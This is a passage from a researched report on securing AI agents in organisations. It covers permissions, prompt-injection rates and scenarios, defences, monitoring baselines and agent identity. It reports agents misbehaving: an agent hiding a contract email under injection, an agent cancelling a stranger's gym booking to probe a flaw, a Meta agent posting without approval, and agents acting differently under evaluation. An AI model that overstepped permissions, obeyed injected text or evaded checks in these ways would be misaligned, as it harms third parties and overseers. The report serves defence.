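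The supplier agent from earlier has the same problem. It has to read emails from outside, see bank details and change them. Restricting it to emails from known suppliers' addresses would help, but not against a thief who has broken into a supplier's mailbox. Meta concedes that some desirable uses will be hard to fit into the rule, including background work where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. The rule does allow an agent's abilities to change during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

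### What the rules leave out

Willison's trifecta doesn't cover destruction. Suppose an agent can read strangers' emails and delete customer records but can't send anything outside the company. A stranger could still use an email to make it delete the records. Meta's rule covers this case because deleting a record changes state.

Neither rule would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The agent could reach a sensitive system and change it, but no untrusted text seems to have been involved, so by Meta's count it had only two of the three properties. Meta states that its rule supplements least privilege and isn't sufficient against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. But its diagram marks the overlap of any two properties as "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). A reader who remembers only the diagram might give an agent far more access than Meta's text supports.

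Insiders are another difficulty. In one scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an agent that installs security patches has broad permission to change files. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. This breaks the Rule of Two only if the company counts requests from its own staff as untrustworthy, and many companies probably wouldn't.

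The Rule of Two also applies to one session at a time. An agent that reads web pages and writes summaries to a shared folder could comply with it. A second agent that reads the folder and updates customer records could also comply, if its designers regarded the folder as trusted. Together, the two agents would create a path from a stranger's web page to the customer database.

Despite these gaps, the rules are useful as a minimum. An agent that has all three properties and no independent check is exposed to a well-known attack. A company can find this out by looking at a list of the agent's permissions, though getting an accurate list may be harder.

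### How organisations give agents access

In *AI Beyond Prompts*, the announcement of a talk, Williams (2026) gives the widely repeated figure that 74% of organisations run AI agents that need their own credentials, and adds that 92% don't replace those credentials at least every 90 days. Regular replacement, called rotation, matters because a stolen copy stops working once the organisation cancels the old credential.

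Both numbers come from a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and both mean less than this suggests. The summary in SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) gives 73%, not 74%, and applies it to "agentic AI or automations" that require credentials. That would include a script that pays suppliers every night, so the share of organisations with agents could be well below 73%.

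The 92% figure covers all non-human credentials, including those of service accounts (logins for software), not just those of agents. It also seems to overstate the problem. SANS Institute describes these organisations as failing to rotate "the majority" of such credentials every 90 days, but the 92% appears to include everyone except the 8% who rotate more than three-quarters of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports that 59% rotate fewer than half and 15% don't know. If these are answers to the same question, the remaining respondents, about 18%, rotate between half and three-quarters, which is a majority. The 59% figure is therefore safer to use, and it still indicates a serious problem.

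The survey in the *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) covered more than 500 security professionals, 85% of them based in the United States. Greene writes that its sponsors had no role in the design, data collection or analysis. That makes it more independent than most surveys on the subject.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, asked more directly about agents in a January 2026 survey. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports 228 responses from IT and security professionals. In 43% of organisations, agents used shared or generic service accounts, and in 31% they worked under a human user's identity. Only 36% gave an agent its own identity. These figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could describe more than one arrangement.

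Shared accounts make it hard to keep permissions narrow. If five agents use one account, that account needs every permission that any of them needs, so each agent also gets the permissions meant for the other four. Agents usually get ambient authority by working under a human's identity. Baron found that only 18% of organisations typically based an agent's access on the agent's own permissions, while 23% used the permissions of the person making the request.

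Most respondents (74%) agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, though 53% agreed only "somewhat". This 74% is unrelated to the SANS figure, and it reflects opinion, since nobody compared the agents' permissions with their tasks. When asked how often agents' credentials changed, 20% said continuously or with each use, 9% said rarely or never, and a third didn't know.

Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for Baron's survey and helped write the questions. Much of the other evidence has a similar conflict of interest. Token Security, which also sells agent security, commissioned a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported in April. It found that 82% of organisations had unknown AI agents in their systems and that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Okta, which sells identity software, reported in *Global CISO Insights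 2026* (2026) that fewer than half of more than 300 security executives could confidently say where their agents were or what those agents could access.

The largest sample comes from *The State of Identity Security 2026* (Aamoth, 2026), which reports a survey by the security company Sophos of 5,000 organisations in 17 countries. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the survey found that 34% of organisations regularly rotate or audit their service accounts and other non-human identities.

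These vendors all benefit if customers worry about agents' access, and none of the surveys inspected actual permissions. But the SANS survey, whose sponsors had no say in it, also found slow credential rotation. The large shares of "don't know" answers are also quite convincing, because respondents have little reason to feign ignorance about their own systems. Many organisations probably give agents shared or long-lived credentials and can't list everything their agents can reach, though the exact percentages are much less certain.

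### One integration and hundreds of customers

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let these companies connect it to other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another using a token instead of a password. Drift therefore held tokens for many companies' systems.

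Salesloft said that attackers had access to its GitHub account at some point between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took Drift customers' tokens (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*). Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens from about 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. CyberScoop quotes Google as saying it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

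Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, has published a detailed timeline of the breach of its Salesforce account. The attacker logged in on 12 August with the stolen credential and spent parts of the next few days learning how Cloudflare organised its data. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was a victim.

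Larsen and colleagues found that the thieves, besides taking customer records, searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys to other services. Customers sometimes paste these into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens, which give software access to its services, in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Permission to read support cases could therefore also give access to customers' systems, a risk that a count of connected systems would not have shown.

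Drift's AI doesn't seem to have played a part in the theft. The attackers took the tokens and used them directly, so an ordinary chat form with the same tokens would have been just as vulnerable. The breach is good evidence about what happens when one product holds access tokens for many organisations, but not about how agents behave. It is hard to see why a chat tool for website visitors needed permission to export the text of every support case. A narrower token would have reduced the harm even after the theft.

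### Employees have wide permissions too

Many employees can also read incoming email, look up customers and send messages outside the company. By Willison's definition, almost every office worker has the lethal trifecta, yet companies don't usually treat this as an emergency. If an agent has the same permissions as the clerk it replaces, it isn't obvious why its reach would be a new problem.

For stolen credentials, this objection is largely right. Thieves will use a token as fully as they can, whether it belongs to an agent or an employee. In April 2026 the web hosting company Vercel (2026) reported that an attacker had compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one of its employees used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and then used the employee's permissions to reach the company's internal systems.

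The objection is weaker when the agent is doing the work, because an agent may use its permissions far more fully than an employee does. A clerk who can open 100,000 customer records may open 40 a day and have no reason to look at most of the others. An agent can search them all to answer one email. Employees also leave many permissions unused because they have forgotten or never knew about them. The unknown power of PocketOS's domain token, for example, did no harm until an agent used it.

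Employees are also more likely than agents to notice that an action is outside their job even if the system allows it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new contract and ask a manager. The agent may decide that renewing helps it finish its work, and try to pay. The supplier and the amount might be within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to sign a contract.

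How often an agent encounters attacks also matters. Suppose a deceptive email fools a clerk one time in 100 and an agent one time in 1,000. If the agent handles ten times as many such emails, it will be fooled as often as the clerk. Each failure could also do more harm, because an agent might export 5,000 customer records in one tool call, whereas a clerk asked to send them out would have time to become suspicious.

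A company that gives an agent the same permissions as a clerk therefore takes on more risk than it had with the clerk. It can reduce that risk by giving the agent only the permissions the clerk used for the task, which her login records may show. If she never exported more than one customer's details at a time, the agent probably doesn't need to either.

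## Context: when what an agent reads changes what it does

Narrow permissions limit the actions an agent can take, but they don't determine which of those it will take. A reviewer can work out what a payment script will do by reading its code.

A company can list the tool calls an agent can make, but it can't know in advance which ones the agent will choose or in what order. An agent with ten tools that takes eight steps could use them in 100 million sequences, before counting what it might write in each call. It will never try most of these, but nobody can check them all to find the harmful ones.

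Part of the uncertainty about what an agent will do comes from its goal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list working towards underspecified objectives as one way agents differ from earlier language model systems. An instruction such as "Keep our supplier records up to date" is convenient because it leaves out the steps, but the agent then has to work them out.

The agent may also fill them in differently each time, which makes testing less informative. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, a tester who does 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, in which case more runs might not help.

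The biggest uncertainty is what the agent will read. Testers can try it on last year's supplier emails but not on next year's, and any of those could change the agent's plan. The company often wants this, since a letter about a bank merger should change the plan, but it also means that strangers partly determine what the agent does.

An agent can go wrong in three ways as a result. In prompt injection, an outsider's text redirects it. In insider misuse, someone the company trusts makes an improper request. In misjudgement, the agent chooses a bad way to do what its user asked, even though nobody is attacking it.

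### Why models follow text they should only read

A language model receives its input as one long run of text, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, and whatever the agent has fetched, such as an email or a web page. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) explains that the model processes safety instructions and hostile text through the same attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates pieces of text to each other. Nothing in the model's architecture separates trusted instructions from untrusted data.

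Databases had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them because a program had pasted the form's contents into its own command. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate the two. A developer can put markers around an email and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but an attacker may still find wording that works.

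Instructions and data are also hard to separate in office work itself. A supplier's email asking for payment into a new account is a request from an outsider, and the agent's job is to deal with it. An agent that ignored every request in its incoming mail would be safe, but it couldn't do that job.

Hostile text can also arrive through the agent's own tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that a tool can send instructions back to the model, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

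### How often prompt injection works

The most detailed public figures come from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government AI institutes in the UK and the US. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios put an agent partway through an ordinary task and let the participant write part of what the agent would read next. In one, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

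In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

These rates depend heavily on the design of the test. They may be too high, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to produce, and real attackers seldom know this much. They could also be too low, because they count every attempt, including beginners' experiments, and participants couldn't adapt to the agent over several exchanges. VentureBeat reports that in a test of a related weakness, where attackers talk a model into breaking its own rules, the success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when attackers had several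 turns.

A company may care less about the rate per attempt than about whether a determined attacker gets through at all. Even the best model did much worse on that measure. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Different tests also give very different rates for the same model. Dziemian and colleagues replayed selected attacks that had already beaten at least one model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, also from The Decoder, gives results for two later models on a newer benchmark.

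| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition, all attempts | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Replay of successful attacks | 1 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Benchmark of strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Benchmark of strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Benchmark of strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
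| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 100. The measured rates are lower, especially for 100 attempts, where the rate is 63%, so some targets probably resist even a persistent attacker. But 63% is far too high for an agent that can change where a company sends its money.

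Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same test, so the improvement between them is probably real. In Anthropic's own browser software, attackers never succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. This impressive result doesn't mean the risk is zero. If each scenario were a single independent test, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would still pass all 129 about a quarter of the time.

Newer models aren't always better at resisting prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outside researchers criticised Anthropic for disclosing only quietly that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking these attacks. The next version, Mythos 5.1, seems to have reversed this. Anthropic describes it as its most robust model to date on the external benchmark.

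Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026. It is also running a three-week contest against agents in software that companies use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The contest should give a better idea of whether the rates from artificial scenarios carry over to real products.

### When the request itself is improper

An insider doesn't need to hide any text. In the agencies' patching scenario, the employee asked for a security patch and added a request to delete the firewall logs "while you are at it". These logs record which connections the firewall allowed or blocked, so deleting them can destroy evidence of an intrusion.

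A filter for prompt injection looks for instructions in places that should only contain data, such as the body of a web page. Here the instruction came from an employee through the normal channel, and the agent understood it correctly. The wording was innocent too, since an administrator short of disk space might ask for the same thing, and the agent should probably do it. The request was improper because this employee had no authority over the logs. The agent didn't check the employee's authority, and its own permissions were enough to delete the logs.

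The company could have the agent's software split the request into parts and check the employee's permission for each one. It could also follow the agencies' advice to isolate agents so that they can't write to logs. Both measures work without anyone having to guess the employee's intent. They are less useful against an insider who has the authority. A manager who is allowed to approve refunds would pass the permission check even when asking an agent to refund a friend for something the friend never bought.

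### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, Australian media reported that an AI agent had harmed a stranger, although nobody had attacked the agent. A man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running Anthropic's Claude, to book him a gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed.

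Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked if the agent could move him up. The agent tested whether it could cancel other people's reservations, and removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. He told the agent to undo the change, and it replied that it couldn't put the other person back.

*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the agent's message to Andrew, which said that the booking system had "zero authorisations checks" on cancelling other people's reservations. Andrew had asked whether such a cancellation was possible, and the agent found out by cancelling a real person's booking. An employee with the same question might have stopped after noticing that the system seemed to accept such requests, or tried it on a colleague's booking with permission.

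The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its goal in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. The joint guidance gives a business example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a reboot.

The gym case is less clear-cut. Moving up a waiting list without waiting means passing other people, so Andrew's request already invited something unfair. A receptionist would have understood this and said no. The gym's software was also at fault, because it should have checked whose reservation the agent was cancelling. A person with some technical skill could have exploited the same flaw, but Andrew doesn't seem to have been looking for one.

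The evidence for the case isn't perfect. Some of Schneier's readers doubted the story because Andrew works for an AI company, and the Australian Signals Directorate relays the ABC News report without mentioning any investigation of its own. But Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the same pattern across dozens of AI breaches, in which agents improvised ways to reach objectives that people had set.

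### The Meta incident

In March 2026 an agent at Meta contributed to a data exposure without changing any settings itself. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported this, using internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

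According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), the employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers had access to internal data about employees and users that they weren't supposed to see. Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, but there was reportedly no evidence that anyone misused the access.

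A Meta spokesperson responded that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", according to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. The spokesperson also said that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that further checks would have avoided the problem. Digital Watch's *AI agent causes internal data leak at Meta* reports that Meta also emphasised that human error could cause similar issues.

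Meta is largely right about this. People often post bad advice on technical forums, and an engineer who follows it can expose just as much data. If one employee's change can open sensitive data to the wrong colleagues, the company has a weakness no matter who suggested the change. An employee also told The Information that other security issues had made the incident more severe.

But posting an answer is an action, and the engineer hadn't approved it. A person who answers a colleague's question usually reads the answer before posting it. If the agent had shown the engineer its draft, they might have noticed the mistake, though this is far from certain. The engineer may also have intended to post the answer anyway. The Verge left that open in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026).

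The incident shows that an agent can have effects beyond its permissions, though one wrong answer can't show that agents give worse advice than people. A reviewer would probably have regarded posting on an internal forum as harmless. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, points out that the agent didn't need privileged access, only "a human to trust its output". If engineers act on an agent's advice without checking it, the agent can in effect use their permissions as well as its own.

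### Permitted steps and unpermitted sequences

An agent can also cause harm when the access controls correctly allow every step it takes. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes an agent that reads a confidential document and later, in the same session, sends something outside the company. It has permission to do both, and the company might have no objection to the message if the agent hadn't read the document first. The argument can be set out as follows:

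1. Ordinary access controls judge each request separately, by asking whether this user may take this action on this resource.
2. To do its job, an agent needs permission for many actions that are harmless or useful on their own.
3. Whether one of these actions does harm can depend on what the agent did earlier.
4. Therefore, controls that judge each request separately will allow some harmful sequences.

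Premise 1 describes most authorisation software fairly well, although companies have some rules that cover more than one step, such as the rule that whoever enters a payment can't also release it. Premise 2 is weaker where permissions are narrow, as when the returns agent can see only one customer's record. Premise 3 is hard to dispute, so the conclusion seems right for any agent with fairly broad permissions.

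A company may still be unable to write down which sequences to forbid. Suppose that during a contract dispute, its legal department asks an agent to send the contract's main clauses to an outside law firm. The agent reads a confidential document and then sends part of it outside the company, just as in Tallam's example. A rule against this sequence would block legitimate work. Without the rule, a thief could get the agent to send the same clauses to an address that looks like a law firm's. A list of approved recipients would help, but it would need updating whenever the company hired a new firm.

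The supplier agent is an even harder case. It makes the same tool calls in the same order whether the email it reads is genuine or a good forgery. You can't tell from the sequence whether the supplier has really changed banks, so someone still has to phone the supplier to check.

Rules about sequences are therefore most useful against combinations that a company never needs, such as looking up dozens of customers and then writing to a courier's website. They are much less useful when honest and dishonest work look the same. Tallam proposes software that tracks what an agent has already done in a session and can refuse, pause or narrow an action. Tallam leaves a full test with live agents to future work.

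### What the defences achieve and what they cost

The simplest defence against prompt injection is a filter that scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions. Anthropic protected an earlier version of its browser agent with such filters, using classifiers (models trained to spot attacks). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an attacker who adapted and combined several known techniques succeeded 1% of the time, and describes this as a meaningful risk. Microsoft also uses "spotlighting", which isolates untrusted text from the rest of the input.

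The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend filters, but say only that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. This caution is justified. Dziemian and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. A test with a fixed set of attacks mostly measures how well a defence stops attacks its designers already know about.

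Filters also hold up legitimate work. Genuine suppliers sometimes email a company to change where it sends their payments, so a filter strict enough to catch every forged request would probably block many real ones. Somebody would then have to read the blocked emails, which would overload the reviewer again.

Using a second model to check the first may give less protection than it seems, because the same text can fool both. Dziemian and colleagues found one attack template that worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. They conclude that companies need defences built into the whole system as well as better-trained models.

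Tallam describes one such design, CaMeL, which plans the steps and the flow of data from the user's trusted request alone. For the supplier agent, a planner that never sees the email might plan to take the account number from the email, find the contract, compare the names, and submit the change. A separate model with no tools then reads the email and can return only the account number. If the email also contains an instruction to forward every contract to a stranger, the agent doesn't follow it, because the plan has no such step.

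This is a much stronger guarantee than a filter can give, but it only protects the plan. The email can still supply a thief's account number, and the system will submit it. The design also makes the agent less useful, because the more firmly a company fixes the plan beforehand, the more the agent behaves like a script. If the supplier writes that one subsidiary will keep the old account until March, the plan has no step for this, and the agent has to stop or ask for help.

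Fokou proposes a different separation, in which the model that reasons can't carry out actions. It sends each proposed action to a separate program, which checks it against rules that the model can't change. To test this, Fokou assumed that an attacker had taken over the model completely, and sent 280 harmful actions straight to the checking program. The program blocked all but about three of them (98.9%), with no false positives. A stricter setting blocked all 280.

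These are good results, but Fokou designed both the system and the test. The test also bypassed the model, so it can't show how often the checks would interrupt an agent during a long, messy job.

Keeping untrusted text away from the plan does not protect against a bad request from a trusted user. In the patching scenario, the employee's message is the trusted request, so a planner would include a step to delete the firewall logs.

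## Detection: telling proper work from misuse

Some harmful actions will get past the filters and permission checks, so an organisation also needs to detect them afterwards. Actions from a valid account are the hardest to detect, because a thief with a clerk's password can open the same customer records as the clerk, using the same software. Monitoring tools look for such thieves by comparing an account's activity with its baseline, a record of the account's normal behaviour.

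*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes several ways to tell proper work from misuse. The simplest is to raise an alert when an account does something for the first time, such as using a new device or opening a new dataset, or when it is active at an hour it has almost never used. Another is to measure volume with a z-score, the number of standard deviations between today's figure and the average. If a clerk opens 40 customer records on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, a day with 90 records has a z-score of 5 and would be investigated at a company that alerts on anything above 3. More elaborate tools learn the usual order of an account's actions and raise an alert when the next action is unlikely.

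Baselines of normal behaviour were hard to maintain even before agents. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), people's normal behaviour shifts, so analysts have to keep retuning the baselines, and a model trained on one company's staff rarely works at another. It also reports that the tools produce far more false positives than analysts can review. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which draws on expert interviews, still recommends baselines for threats nobody has seen before, but reports that hand-written descriptions of known attacks have historically worked better.

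### The signals an agent weakens

Night-time activity isn't suspicious for an agent that routinely works through the night. If the agent runs in a data centre, its location reveals little about who is directing it. It can also use the mailbox, the contract store and the payment system within the same minute, which would look strange for a clerk but is the agent's ordinary job.

Volume becomes a weaker signal too, because it varies with the agent's tasks. An agent might read 20 records for one request and 20,000 for the next. Suppose it averages 5,000 a day with a standard deviation of 6,000. If a stranger's email gets it to copy customer data and it reads 15,000 records that day, the z-score is only about 1.7, and no alarm goes off.

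An agent can distort the baseline of normal activity for the person it works for. If it uses a clerk's account, the monitoring tool logs her as opening thousands of records a day. A thief who steals her password could then copy 4,000 records without standing out, although the same theft would have been obvious when she worked alone and opened 40 a day.

Comparing people with their colleagues has a similar problem. Valente and Zalewski give the example of a person who opens six times as many files as their peers. An employee who starts using an agent could easily exceed that on the first morning. Once the whole team uses agents, a thief would have to take far more files to be noticed. In another example, an administrator looks up basic facts about a system and then carries out many operations quickly, which suggests that an agent is helping. This pattern is a useful warning only while administrators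 rarely use agents.

Using AI to read the logs may not help. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that language models often reported harmless activity as a possible attack. They seemed to give too much weight to unusual names and high-volume activity, and high volume is normal for many agents.

AWS recommends "living baselines" that adapt as agents change. These should cut false alarms when an agent gets a new kind of task. However, an attacker who gradually steals more might shift the baseline until the theft looks normal.

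### Narrow agents may be easier to monitor than people

An agent that does one job should have a steadier routine than a clerk with the same job. To match invoices to orders, for example, an agent might read one mailbox, query one database and write to one payment queue. A clerk also covers for sick colleagues, changes roles and looks things up out of curiosity. If the agent contacts a fourth system, something has probably gone wrong.

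*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) similarly argues that programmed objectives and constraints make agents more predictable than people in some respects. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* lists signals that suit software accounts better than activity at odd hours does, such as a connection to a new system, a new destination outside the company, or an abnormal number of calls.

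This is a better argument for building narrow agents than for using baselines. If a company knows that an agent needs only three systems, it can block access to any others instead of waiting for an alarm. The baseline is then mostly useful for limits that permissions don't express well, such as how much the agent normally reads. It still won't catch misuse that looks like the agent's routine work, such as a change prompted by a forged supplier email.

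A general-purpose assistant has no such routine and adapts to nearly every new task. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* acknowledges that it is hard to tell an agent that has legitimately adapted from one that an attacker has compromised.

### Logs that name the wrong actor

Even when an analyst spots a suspicious action, the log may not show who took it. Suppose the payment system records that M. Patel changed a supplier's account number. If Patel's agent uses her token, the record would be the same whether the change was made by Patel, her agent, or an intruder who stole the token. If she tells an analyst that she didn't make the change, the analyst still won't know whether to stop the agent or look for an intruder.

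Baron's survey suggests that this is common, since many organisations run agents under a human user's identity or on shared accounts. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that sharing credentials with agents and running agents under a local user account both undermine accountability. These practices weaken non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that the person can't later deny it. Non-repudiation matters most in areas such as financial transactions and health records.

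The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that detection models tuned to normal behaviour may miss an impostor with an agent's credentials until a confirmed anomaly appears. In their procurement scenario, a trusted identity delays detection.

Delegation makes the record harder to follow. An agent may hand part of a task to another agent, which creates a third, and the operators may not see every step. In another of the agencies' scenarios, several agents work together to approve payments or update records and make an error. One planned the work, another retrieved information and another carried it out. Each agent's logs record only part of what happened, so it is difficult to tell which agent caused the error. Tools may also act outside what the organisation monitors. If an agent asks an outside service to convert a document, the company's logs may show the request but not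 where the service sent the document.

More logging doesn't automatically solve the problem of telling proper work from misuse. The agencies note that agents' long reasoning chains produce very large logs, much of which can be repetitive or useless for oversight.

Some researchers try to recognise agents by what they do on a computer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) evaluates a rule for finding agents that employees run without permission. The rule looks for a program that runs code, has a connection to the internet over the port used for secure web traffic, and has started a shell, directly or through another program. It doesn't need the agent's name, so in principle it can find agents that nobody has catalogued. But a developer's ordinary script could also match it, and knowing that an agent is running on Patel's laptop doesn't prove that the agent changed the account number.

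### Labelling each action

A better record would list the agent, the person responsible for it and the task. The payment system might then record that the supplier-records agent changed the number on behalf of M. Patel while handling request 4182.

The agencies recommend making each agent a "distinct principal", with its own identity and cryptographic keys. The organisation would keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents running, and refuse access to any unregistered agent. An intruder with Patel's password could no longer pass for her agent, and the agent's actions would be distinguishable from hers. Valente and Zalewski's design also records which human controls each agent.

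The task label lets a monitoring tool detect actions that don't fit the task. If request 4182 is about a returned parcel, the agent has no reason to change a supplier's bank details, even though the agent and the user are both genuine. The label is only useful if it comes from a system the agent can't influence, because an agent that describes its own task might repeat what it read in a stranger's email. The agencies suggest cryptographic checks on task definitions, which would show whether anyone had altered them.

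A correct label doesn't prove that an action was proper. If a stranger's email hijacks the supplier agent, the record will still correctly show the agent, Patel and the request. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) also includes the idea of tracking where an agent's prompts and input data came from. An analyst could then see that the agent had read the stranger's email just before it acted.

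### The state of agent identity standards

A NIST draft by Booth and colleagues proposed a project on agent identity in February 2026. Much of the draft consists of questions, including how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's actions back to a person's authorisation. The comment period ended in April, and the draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project would cover agents inside an enterprise and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

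NIST has since published related advice. In its August post, *Back to the Future*, it urged organisations to build on existing identity standards. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October. NIST has not yet published the practical guide with worked examples. The NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, lists a draft project description as part of future planning on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

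Companies can give an agent its own identity without waiting for this guide. NIST points to OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running software. Okta's product for managing agents' identities became generally available on 30 April, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026). The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published version 1.0 of its design guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March.

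It is harder to keep the identity and limits of the original request attached as one agent delegates to another. A specification called Transaction Tokens is designed to do this, but NIST describes such efforts as still evolving. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is in the early phases of work on tying consumers' agents to their users. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members work on digital identity, told NIST that there is a gap between what people and agents expect of identity systems and what organisations have implemented.

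Forkast reported in mid-2026 that nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity. In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies also had no unified system for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Why most alarms can be false

Knowing who acted makes an alarm easier to investigate, but an organisation may still have too many alarms. Suppose its staff and software take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. If its monitoring catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 9 true alarms and 10 false ones each day.

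Now agents increase the total to a million actions a day, 10 of them still harmful. The monitoring is as accurate as before, but it raises about 1,000 false alarms and the same 9 true ones.

| Actions per day | Harmful actions | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 47% |

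If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm, the first case takes about three hours a day. The second takes 168 hours of work a day, or 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts, and more than 99% of the alarms they check are false. To get back to 10 false alarms, the company would have to cut its false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001%.

The last row assumes that harmful actions grow in proportion to the total. Nearly half the alarms are true again, but the analysts have even more alarms to check, and 100 harmful actions go unnoticed every day. It isn't clear which case is more realistic. A fixed number of outside attackers might not attack more often because the company uses agents, but an agent's own mistakes probably do increase with the amount of work it does.

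The sum overstates the problem in one way, because it counts every alarm separately. An agent that repeats the same harmless step might cause 600 of the 1,000 alarms, and an analyst could dismiss those together. But the analyst might also dismiss a harmful action by the same agent if it were grouped with them.

### Joining events across systems

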